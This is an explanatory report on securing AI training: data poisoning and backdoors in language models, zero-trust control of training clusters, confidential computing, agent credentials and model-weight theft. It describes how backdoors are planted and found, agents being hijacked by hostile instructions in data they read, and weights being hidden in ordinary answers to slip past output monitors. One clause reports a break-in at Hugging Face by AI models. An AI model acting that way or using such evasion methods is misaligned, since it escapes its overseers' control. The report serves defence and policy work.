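With these documents, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a prompt on which the backdoor fired only 8% of the time would still have a 93% chance of counting as a success. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times.

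The experiment shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive later clean training, a question the 2025 study had left open. It does not show that 250 documents are enough for a behaviour like this. A poisoning rate of 0.1% came to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in single training runs. Models of all three sizes were also trained on the same amount of text. The results therefore suggest that larger models are easier to poison, but not that a fixed number of documents still works as the dataset grows.

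Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a different attack, which made models favour one company over a rival. Their poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the chosen company on 71.5% of test questions, up from 52.5% without poisoning. After clean fine-tuning, the gap from an unpoisoned model shrank to less than three percentage points, and smaller models kept more of the effect. One plausible explanation is that clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary answers that can correct a general preference but no examples of a secret trigger. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken planted opinions, but developers shouldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor.

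### Official advice and the attacks it stops

The main official guidance is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence suppliers and infrastructure operators to review the guidance. The guidance recommends the following measures, among others.

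| Measure | How it works | Attack it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance ledger | A signed record, open only to additions, lists each item's source and every change | An insider who quietly alters data | Poison already in the source |
| Hashes | The publisher lists a hash for each item, and the downloader discards mismatches | Swapped content on an expired domain | Content poisoned before the publisher computed the hash |
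| Signatures | The publisher signs the original, and staff sign their own changes | An outsider who substitutes a different dataset | A poisoned original, or a dishonest signer |
| Trusted storage | The developer keeps data in a signed database and checks its certificate before each training run | Tampering between collection and training | Anything poisoned on arrival |
| Checks on acquired data | The developer inspects data before storing it and asks the supplier for a certification | Crude poison and careless suppliers | Well-written poison that the supplier also missed |
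| Random or delayed snapshots | The collector copies pages in random order, or waits for reviewers | Edits timed to beat reviewers | Subtle edits that reviewers accept |
| Agreement among sites | The developer accepts an item only if many websites carry it | Poison on a few sites | A campaign across thousands of sites |

Checking hashes gives strong protection against swapped content but can reject a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have rejected 62% of the surviving images. Website owners often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash. More tolerant hashes would accept these altered images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of the data, if copyright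 and storage costs allow.

Delaying snapshots would help protect against timed edits. For English Wikipedia, the same researchers estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reversed before release from 50% to 90%. Developers don't control Wikipedia's timetable, but they can compare one snapshot with the next and drop passages that volunteers have since removed.

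Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because they have no official version to hash and often no trusted editor. NSA advises organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. The example firm can follow this advice when fine-tuning, but frontier developers depend on the open web. Agreement among sites is also weak protection against the comment campaign that Graf and colleagues describe, since the attacker would repeat the same claim across thousands of pages. A developer would need to count agreement only among independent publishers and exclude comments.

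Some of the advice looks weaker after later research. NSA suggests adding clean data to outweigh a small amount of poisoned data, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data mattered little. The agency also treats an abrupt change in a model's accuracy as a likely sign of an attack, but a backdoor may not change accuracy until somebody uses the trigger.

Each of the example firm's customers can sign its export, and the firm can store the original unchanged, record every cleaning step and have the training job verify the hashes before it starts. These steps would stop an intruder from altering the records on the rented cluster. They would not reveal a malicious support message already in the export, so the firm should also record which fields outsiders can write to and inspect those more closely.

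### What a random check can find

Suppose 250 of the 100 million items in a dataset are poisoned. If a developer checks a random fraction *f* of the items, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned item is very close to 1 − (1 − *f*)^250.

| Share checked | Items checked | Chance of including at least one poisoned item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | About 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | About 22% |
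| 1% | 1 million | About 92% |

At one minute per item, the 1% check would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poison, and one unfamiliar command in a manual is harder to notice than a page that breaks into gibberish. If reviewers recognised one in ten of the poisoned items they saw, the chance of finding any would fall from 92% to 22%.

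Recognising a single poisoned item can still expose the whole attack. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, every poisoned document contained the same download command, so a developer who noticed it once could search the entire dataset for the download address. Random checks work better if reviewers can easily start such a search and if the developer checks risky sources more heavily than trusted ones.

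### Filtering before training

Software can examine every item, but even a good filter may miss enough poisoned items for an attack to succeed. If a filter catches 90% of the 250 poisoned items, 25 remain, which is fewer than the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. An attacker who expects this can plant ten times as many items, 2,500, so that about 250 get through.

False alarms matter less than they do in most security systems. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean items, it will flag about 100,000 of them. Investigating them all would be expensive, but a developer can discard them and lose very little data.

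Most existing filters screen for poor writing, duplicates or the wrong language, not attacks. They also tend to evaluate whole pages, so a poisoned comment under a good article can get through. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and flagging text that has appeared since the previous crawl. Removing comments blocks this route completely, but the developer also loses useful discussions.

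Poisoned text that reads naturally is harder to detect. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly all of it, and their poisoned documents contained no conversation format that a filter could search for. NSA concedes that filtering at this scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribes no method, but it asks developers of foundation models for evidence that their filters work, such as test results. A buyer should ask whether those tests included natural-looking poison, since a high score on gibberish is weak evidence that a filter can catch it.

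### Looking for a backdoor after training

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Microsoft (2026) announced research on detecting backdoors in open-weight models and described it as groundwork for a practical scanner. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes two main types of scanner that run the model. One type queries the model to find the output the attacker wants. The other reconstructs the trigger from training examples that the model leaks and from patterns in its outputs and internal calculations. A buyer should ask how many clean and how many poisoned models a scanner was tested on. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about an 11% chance of clearing all ten clean models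 in a test.

Inputs that only resemble a backdoor's trigger can also help an investigator decide where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds such inputs. For a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" near the top. For another model, which dropped its safety restrictions when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these inputs set off the backdoors.

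Other researchers look for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both models had only about 360 million parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat the rule that picked out the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports an earlier, less accurate method that scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That method also needed examples of backdoored models for comparison.

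Investigators can do much more once they know a backdoor's trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a fixed phrase and found internal features that separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly. Some of those features did not control the language switch, so disabling them would not necessarily remove the backdoor, but disabling certain others suppressed the switch.

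The example firm should scan the downloaded model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned version afterwards. A positive result is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the firm should not treat a negative one as grounds for giving the model more access. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the system, restricting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. These limits can contain a malicious command whatever triggers it, but they offer little protection against a backdoor that makes the model write subtly flawed code.

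### What no requirement settles

The rules and guidance set no limit on the share of training data that can be unverified. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and section 1513 of the US defence act both mention data poisoning, and NIST's AI profile lets developers use data of unknown origin if they list it. A percentage would be a poor limit. If a rule allowed 1% of the data to be unverified, the largest models in the 2025 study could have included 2.6 billion unchecked tokens, about 6,000 times as many as the attack needed. A cap on each outsider's contribution would fit the evidence better, but developers would struggle to enforce it against someone using thousands of accounts.

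It is also unclear when a developer must test for backdoors. NIST's voluntary profile recommends scanning for them, and Article 15 may call for some testing of high-risk systems, but neither specifies a test or a pass mark. Developers cannot prove that a model has no backdoor, but they could be required to run a current scanner and disclose the result. Attackers could still test their poisoned data against any publicly available scanner first. Buyers can already require such scans by contract, and should require a new one when better methods appear.

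These instruments also do not settle who pays when an upstream dataset was poisoned. NSA makes the organisation that uses the data responsible for checking it, but its advice does not determine legal liability. If a poisoned comment reached the example firm's base model, the agency would probably claim first against the firm, which may have no contract with the dataset's publisher.

The guidance recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contained no known compromised material, but a supplier that never checked could truthfully sign. A contract would be more useful to the firm if it required the supplier to describe its checks, preserve the data for investigators and share the cost of retraining. Publishers of free datasets have little reason to agree to these terms, so the firm may have to accept the risk or buy data from a supplier that will. The firm's signed exports and stored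 hashes would at least help it show whether any poisoning came from a customer's records or was already in the model it downloaded.

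## Controlling access to a training cluster under zero-trust rules

Signed exports and stored hashes protect training data only while the checks keep running, and an intruder with the right account can switch them off. Zero trust limits what any one account can do. US rules require federal agencies to use it but seldom require it for a private developer's cluster. A developer that adopts it voluntarily can apply most of the design to logins, datasets and checkpoints. Traffic between processors during a training run moves too fast for individual checks, so engineers protect it in other ways.

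### Seven tenets and the path of one request

NIST SP 800-207 (Rose et al., 2020) sets out seven tenets of zero trust and describes them as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve.

| Tenet | Meaning on a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource | Datasets, checkpoints, processors and the program that schedules jobs all need protection |
| All communication needs protection, wherever it starts | Traffic that never leaves the data centre counts too |
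| Access lasts for one session and covers only the task | Permission to read one dataset gives no access to the next |
| Policy is dynamic and weighs identity, device and behaviour | The same engineer may get in from a patched laptop and not from an old one |
| The organisation monitors the security of all its equipment | A server with outdated firmware can lose its access to the weights |
| Checks come before access and continue during it | A job that asks for new data halfway through faces a new check |
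| The organisation collects information and improves its policy | Job and login records help to tighten the rules |

Three components handle each request. The policy engine makes the decision, the policy administrator carries it out, and the policy enforcement point is the gate that opens or stays shut. If an engineer at the example firm wants to read a fine-tuning dataset, the request goes through these steps:

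1. The engineer's laptop contacts the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the storage.
2. The gateway holds the connection and forwards the request to the policy administrator, which works closely with the engine.
3. The engine applies the firm's policy to what it knows about the engineer, the laptop and current threats, then logs its decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the administrator creates a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open.
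5. The gateway watches the session and closes it when the work ends or the engine withdraws its approval.

Rose and colleagues call everything behind the gateway an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where staff trust everyone because everyone has passed the same checkpoint. They advise making the zone as small as possible.

The components exchange these decisions over a control plane, separate from the connections that carry the data. Intruders who take over the control plane could approve their own requests. Something like this may have happened to Cloud One, a US Air Force cloud platform built on zero trust. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, Bernstein (2026) cites one source who said that intruders had used a software flaw to reach the platform's control plane, though the Pentagon has not confirmed the attack. John Kindervag, who devised the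 zero-trust model, told Bernstein, without referring to Cloud One, that any failure of a system calling itself zero trust is "a policy failure in some part of the process". That definition blames every failure on the people applying the model and none on the model itself. A developer would do better to assume that the software making the decisions also has flaws, and to patch and monitor it first.

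### What agencies must do under M-22-09

OMB turned the design into duties for agencies in January 2022, with the memo M-22-09. Young (2022), in *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles*, set goals for the end of fiscal 2024, which was 30 September of that year. The goals fall under five pillars:

- **Identity:** staff use accounts that the agency manages, with a second login factor that resists phishing, such as a smart card.
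- **Devices:** the agency keeps a complete inventory of its devices and can detect and respond to incidents on them.
- **Networks:** the agency encrypts its internal web traffic and address lookups, and starts to break its network into isolated parts.
- **Applications and workloads:** the agency treats every application as if it were open to the internet, tests it, and welcomes outsiders' reports of flaws.
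- **Data:** the agency sorts data by sensitivity and monitors access to it.

The pillars come from CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model*, which also has three themes that apply to all of them: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. Version 2.0 grades an organisation's progress in four stages, from traditional through initial and advanced to optimal. Agencies can use the model to measure their progress, but it sets no deadline of its own.

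GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) examined 22 civilian agencies and found that by August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, only five had addressed all of the selected guidance in their plans. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things. Thirteen agencies had documented the maturity of all their most valuable and highest-impact systems, six had done so in part, and three had not done so.

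Those last figures come from FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026), whose headline overstates the result. GAO audited plans, so one of the five agencies could still have weak controls, and an agency could also be doing better than its plan suggests. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has no central plan but tracks its component agencies' progress against CISA's model.

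One of GAO's 40 recommendations is that the Department of Energy, which runs some of the government's largest supercomputers, identify all the actors in its systems, meaning the people and programs that request access. Administrators need to know which accounts exist before they can write sensible access rules for them.

### The Pentagon's 91 activities

The Pentagon has its own zero-trust strategy, published in October 2022, with 152 activities. The Pentagon's components must complete at least 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027). The other 61 make up an advanced level. DefenseScoop reported in December 2025 that the target covers unclassified and secret networks.

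NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 91 activities into three phases. The discovery phase has 14 activities for finding out what data, applications, devices and accounts an organisation has. Phase One has 36, which build a secure foundation, and Phase Two has 41, which begin to connect the separate security tools. NSA (2026) released the detailed instructions for Phase One and Phase Two on 30 January.

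Pentagon officials have also planned a version 2.0 of the strategy, with separate target and advanced levels for types of systems the first version left out. The number of required outcomes will differ for each. A contractor whose agreement mentions the strategy should confirm which version applies.

The 2027 deadline remained in place in November 2026, but the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, was still looking for a company to build a prototype identity system. The agency called such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA's director, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, also warned that operating a zero-trust network is "non-trivial" and that giving one to an untrained command would not work (Harper (2026), in *DISA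 boss highlights need for training, standardization*), and a small developer faces the same difficulty with fewer people.

### When the rules reach a private cluster

None of these documents directly binds a developer's own training cluster. Private organisations may use SP 800-207 voluntarily, M-22-09 is addressed to agencies, and NSA says its guidelines are meant to "assist" defence contractors and others.

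Federal security law covers systems that contractors operate for an agency, which can include a private cluster. A separate presidential memorandum applied the zero-trust requirements of Executive Order 14028 to national security systems. Defence contractors that process controlled information must apply SP 800-171, many of whose controls overlap with zero trust, and CMMC checks their compliance. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to a zero-trust architecture for their most capable models.

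M-22-09 can also affect a supplier's staff without affecting its machines. Contractors must use a phishing-resistant method to log in to agency systems, so the example firm's engineers will need suitable security keys or cards for that work. The memo doesn't require them to use the same keys or cards on the rented cluster, but the firm should require it anyway.

### A researcher starts a job

On many research clusters, a researcher logs in to a shared machine and submits a job to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to free processors. The job runs under the researcher's account and can access everything the researcher can. An attacker who steals the researcher's password can log in and open every project the researcher has worked on.

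Under zero trust, the researcher logs in to the scheduler itself, using a phishing-resistant second factor and a laptop that the policy engine has checked. The permission covers one project and a set number of processors. Researchers mostly work by typing commands, and Young advised that identity systems support people who log in through scripts and command-line tools.

Checking a researcher's identity for every job is inconvenient because a researcher may submit dozens a day, some from a script that runs overnight, when nobody is there to touch a security key. A common compromise is to check the researcher thoroughly once in the morning and issue a certificate that expires that evening. The scheduler requires another check, or a second person's approval, only for unusual requests, such as a job that needs the whole cluster. An attacker who infects the researcher's laptop at noon can still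 use the certificate for the rest of the day, but this is a much shorter exposure than a stolen password that works for years.

Someone must also be able to reach the cluster when the login system fails. M-22-09 allows emergency procedures but advises making them slow and difficult for an attacker to exploit, and gives in-person verification and live video as examples. Live video is weaker evidence of identity now than in 2022 because AI can imitate a face and voice in real time. The example firm should require the person requesting access to appear in person, or ask two colleagues to confirm the request through separate channels.

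Even a perfect login check can't stop an authorised researcher from switching a run to the wrong dataset. To catch that, the firm could set the scheduler to accept only configurations that a second person has approved, and to check that the configuration file's hash matches the approved version's before the job starts.

### The job reads its data

A training job can have its own account, but it can't authenticate with a smart card as a person can. An identity service instead identifies the job indirectly, by checking which server it runs on, the hash of its code, and who started it. The service then gives the job a short-lived credential that allows it to read the datasets in its approved configuration and nothing else.

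Long training runs are hard to combine with short-lived credentials. If a credential lasts an hour and a run lasts three weeks, the job has to renew it about 500 times without human help. An outage of the identity service could then stop thousands of processors. Engineers often avoid the problem by pasting a storage key into the script, but anyone who reads the script then gets a key that never expires. A safer design lets running jobs keep their access for a fixed grace period during an outage but admits no new jobs.

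Checking every read can also be slow. If a dataset has 100 million items in separate files and each check takes a millisecond, the checks add up to about 28 hours of waiting, split across the machines. If engineers pack the items into 10,000 larger files, the total falls to ten seconds. Most clusters check only once for the whole dataset, which reduces security little because the job needs all of the data anyway.

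A job whose data is already on the cluster rarely needs internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

### Processors exchange data

During a training run, each processor works on a different part of the data, and the processors must then combine their results before adjusting the weights. They do this over a network that lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the operating system. Messages take a few microseconds and don't pass through a gateway. Adding one would remove the network's speed advantage.

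By a rough estimate, a one-millisecond check before each communication step could add days to a training run. In ring all-reduce, a common method, *N* processors pass partial sums round a ring in 2(*N* − 1) successive steps, which is 2,046 steps for 1,024 processors. The checks would add about two seconds to every exchange and more than two days to a run with 100,000 exchanges. Real systems often use methods with fewer successive steps, but they may also exchange data several times in each round of training.

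Rose and colleagues require access checks for each session rather than each message. They also describe an "enclave" design, in which one gateway guards a group of machines that cannot each have their own, and they concede that it may not protect each machine individually. Cluster engineers take roughly this approach. The scheduler checks each server when the job begins, the network puts those servers in a partition that no other job can reach, and the system clears their memory before the next job.

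Within the partition, every server trusts every other. If each server holds eight of the 1,024 processors, there are 128 servers, and an intruder on any one of them may be able to read the weights passing through it and alter the sums it sends on. The altered sums would reach every copy of the model. The firm can reduce the risk by checking each server's firmware before it joins, banning human logins to the servers during a run, and stopping the run if one server's results differ sharply from the rest. A careful attacker could still make changes small enough that they might not trigger that last check.

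Encryption would at least stop someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic. Some network equipment can encrypt at full speed, but many clusters leave internal traffic unencrypted because their owners regard the building as secure, a perimeter-based assumption that zero trust rejects. M-22-09 calls for agencies to encrypt and authenticate all traffic, including internal traffic, "as soon as practicable". In the near term, however, it focuses on web traffic and DNS lookups, and processors in a training run use neither to exchange results. An agency could therefore meet the memo's immediate goals while leaving its training cluster's fast network unencrypted.

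### The job saves a checkpoint

A checkpoint from which training can resume is usually much larger than the final weights. With a common training method, it also holds a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages per weight. The total is about 14 bytes per parameter, or nearly a terabyte for the example firm's model. Write speed matters here too, because processors may sit idle while the job saves the file.

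The job needs permission to create new checkpoints and to read its latest one after a crash. It doesn't need to change old ones. If storage forbids overwriting, an intruder who takes over the job can add a bad checkpoint but can't destroy the good ones. The job should also record each file's hash in a place where it can add entries but not edit them, and check the hash before resuming, so that nobody can swap the file in between. Engineers who test a checkpoint can use a separate account that sends questions to the model without reading the file. (The next section deals with keeping copies from leaving the cluster.)

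A three-week run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 504 checkpoints, or almost 500 terabytes, so the firm has to delete most of them. Because a saboteur would want permission to delete checkpoints, the firm can give that permission to a separate account and delay each deletion by a few days so that a person can cancel it.

### Confidential computing on rented processors

All these controls depend on the honesty of whoever runs the machines. The example firm rents its cluster, so the owner's administrators could read a server's memory during training. Confidential computing, which the EU's Code of Practice requires where appropriate, is designed to prevent this.

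The main processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The AI processor verifies its firmware at startup and exchanges only encrypted data with the virtual machine. Each chip then signs a report of its identity and the software it has loaded. The firm checks these reports, a step called remote attestation, before it sends the key that unlocks its data and weights. If the administrators have changed the software, the reports won't match and the firm withholds the key.

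Nvidia brought this method to its AI processors with the H100. That chip does not encrypt its working memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and is hard to tap. The next generation, Blackwell, extended encryption to the direct links between processors, which matters for training because a large model does not fit on one chip. The method slows work most when data keeps moving in and out of the processor, and much less when the processor is mostly calculating on data it already holds.

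Researchers have broken the protection in several ways. In February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed a flaw that let someone with administrator rights on an AMD server load forged microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor, and defeat the encryption of virtual machines. AMD could fix the flaw with an update.

An attack called TEE.fail exploits a flaw that is harder to fix. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory chips. By watching the encrypted traffic, they recovered secret keys that the processor uses to sign its reports. With those keys they could forge a report for a machine that had no protection. A customer's trust in the Nvidia processor depends partly on the main processor's report, so the researchers did not have to break the Nvidia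 processor itself. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That answer is reasonable for a laptop thief but doesn't help the example firm, because the cluster's owner keeps the machines in its own building. Confidential computing protects well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator without physical access to the servers. The firm still depends on contracts, inspections and locked cages for protection against an owner who is willing to open them. Confidential computing also doesn't verify that the code it protects is safe, so a poisoned training script can run inside a protected virtual machine with a valid attestation report.

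### AI agents with their own credentials

AI agents make a growing share of the requests on a cluster. The example firm might ask an agent to find out why a training job keeps crashing. The agent would need credentials to read logs, edit a configuration file and restart the job.

Access rules have mostly dealt with people and fixed programs. A person can hold a security key, answer questions and lose a job for misconduct. A backup program has no judgement, but it does the same thing every night, so its permissions can be narrow and any change in its behaviour is suspicious. An AI agent can't be identified by a fingerprint or fired for misconduct, and its normal behaviour varies with each task, which makes the behavioural checks in SP 800-207 hard to use. NSA's primer divides the things that need authentication into people, "non-person entities" (which it groups with devices) and applications,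 but an agent doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

Agents can also be manipulated through the data they read. If a support message in the training data contains a hostile instruction, an agent that reads the message while investigating a crash may follow it. The agent's requests would still come from the right account with genuine credentials, so identity checks would not stop them. Rose and colleagues described part of this risk in 2020, warning that an attacker might induce an automated program to do something the attacker had no permission to do. They added that such programs often face weaker login checks than people.

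When an agent uses an engineer's account, it gets all of the engineer's access, and no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer deleted a file. Each agent should have its own identity, tied in the records to the person who started it, with access only to what both the task and that person's role allow. Its credential should expire when the task ends. If the agent starts other agents, they should get less access than it has.

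There is still little official advice on controlling an AI system's access to other systems. Under Britain's 2025 code for AI security, developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems to function, and should assess the risks. In the United States, NIST plans two control overlays for AI agents but had posted neither by October 2026.

The most direct official treatment is NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from February that proposes a project and lists questions for industry. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* summarises the main question as how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's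 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. This work does not yet include requirements for developers or tests for assessors.

Stanton argued that the Pentagon must automate changes to its networks and defend them "agentically" to keep up with attackers who use AI, but cautioned that an automated change to a complicated network could have serious knock-on effects. He also told Harper that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models called for no special defences, because the measures that keep out a hostile AI system also keep out one that has gone astray. His reasoning is sound for a system trying to get in, but it doesn't help with an agent that already has a valid account, which will be the more common case on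 a training cluster.

Until better standards exist, the example firm can rely on limits that work whatever the agent intends. The crash-fixing agent can have a copy of the logs and a test partition with a few processors. It can propose a change to the configuration for a person to approve before the real job restarts. The firm should ask for approval only at points like this, because an engineer who has to approve 200 harmless commands in an afternoon will probably not read the next one carefully.

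### Decisions the rules leave to the developer

No federal zero-trust document sets a maximum size for a trust zone, so an assessor has no figure to compare a developer's zone with. "As small as possible" could mean one server or a partition of 100,000 processors, and for a large training run the developer can honestly say that the whole partition is the smallest zone that works. Per-request checks inside the fast network are not practical with the methods described here, so a useful rule would instead cover who may log in to the servers, how the operator verifies a server before it joins, and whether the links carry encrypted traffic.

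Rose and colleagues also don't specify how long a session can last. They call for continual monitoring and for new checks when something changes, but leave the timing to each organisation's policy. A three-week job could pass one check at the start and count as a single session. A developer could instead require a new check after events such as a restart, a server replacement or a request for new data, and still let the job run uninterrupted most of the time.

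The owner of a rented cluster makes many of these decisions. Before the example firm uploads its customers' records, it should get the owner to agree in writing to a partition reserved for the firm, encrypted links where the equipment supports them, and a log of every administrator who accesses the servers. It should also ask who operates the policy engine. If the owner does, the owner's staff can grant themselves access to the firm's data, and the firm may find out only by reading that log.

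## Protecting model weights from theft

Once thieves have copied a model's weights, they no longer need access to the developer's cluster. Leading developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing weights, but Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer can reliably stop a capable state. Current rules largely let each developer decide how strong an attacker it should be able to withstand.

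### Why thieves want the weights

A model's weights hold the results of a developer's spending on data, processors and research in one set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on weights for this reason. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model, by contrast, cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

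A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can close the account of a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack, but it can't see what anyone asks a stolen copy. The thief can fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Weights are easier to guard than most trade secrets. Nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes of weights, and few jobs require a full copy, whereas many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can remember it. A developer that guards only its weights can therefore still lose its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identified 44 ways to obtain those methods, including casual conversation and conference talks. The report notes that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

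There is little public evidence that model weights have been stolen. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though a careful spy would leave no public record. The two findings are compatible because both leaks began with copies that the developers had shared with outsiders, so nobody had to break in.

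### How long a theft takes

The example firm's model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. An attacker could copy all of it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes. If the firm caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 14 days.

| Size of the stolen files | At one gigabit per second | Capped at 10 gigabytes a day | Five exits, each with its own 10-gigabyte cap |
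|---|---|---|---|
| 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 14 days | 2.8 days |
| 40 gigabytes (the same model at about four bits per weight) | 5 minutes | 4 days | 19 hours |
| 2 terabytes (a hypothetical frontier model) | 4.4 hours | 200 days | 40 days |

Compression and extra exits multiply each other's effect. A thief can take a different part of the model through each exit, such as a separate internet connection or a cloud region that holds its own copy. A developer therefore has to cap the total outbound traffic from all copies of a model. A cap only delays a theft, and a delay of 14 days is of little use if nobody examines the traffic until the end of the month.

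*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a thief who has taken over a serving machine while a defender inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief has to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers, for example in the choice between two equally good words. If each token hides one bit and takes up about four bytes, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens. Stealing the 140-gigabyte model would then take almost 450 days, and the 40-gigabyte version almost 130. A thief can compress the weights more than a company that serves the model can, because the stolen file doesn't need to run quickly before it is unpacked and repaired.

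### RAND's attack categories and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 kinds of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or isolated networks
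- unauthorised physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery or blackmail

The researchers usually included an attack only if they found evidence that someone had used it or something similar. They also included a few because several experts said that secret cases exist, though outsiders can't verify those cases.

RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them roughly as follows.

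| Level | What the defences should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Someone trying passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | A criminal who attacks many firms and robs the weakest |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | A ransomware gang, or an engineer who wants to sell a copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | An intelligence service with a long list of targets |
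| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The same service, with this model at the top of its list |

The first four levels require that a system "can likely thwart" these attacks, but level 5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim it would. The levels are also informed estimates based on expert judgement, rather than results of a standard test. RAND's feasibility scores for the attacks are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

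RAND mainly advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software interfaces to the weights. It also recommended insider-threat programmes, simulated attacks by outside testers, and confidential computing. For the highest security level, it added isolated networks and physical limits on outgoing data.

### What level 5 would take

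Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from frontier developers. The draft adds to NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and covers only measures that take years to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

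Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To resist such an attacker, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, machines that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave would stay within one building and have no direct network connection to any other enclave. Staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

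The clearest drawbacks are long lead times and lost productivity. Chip makers need years to add security features, and builders have to plan a data centre's shielding from the start. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such a network would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon. It had postponed matching physical controls to prioritise other work.

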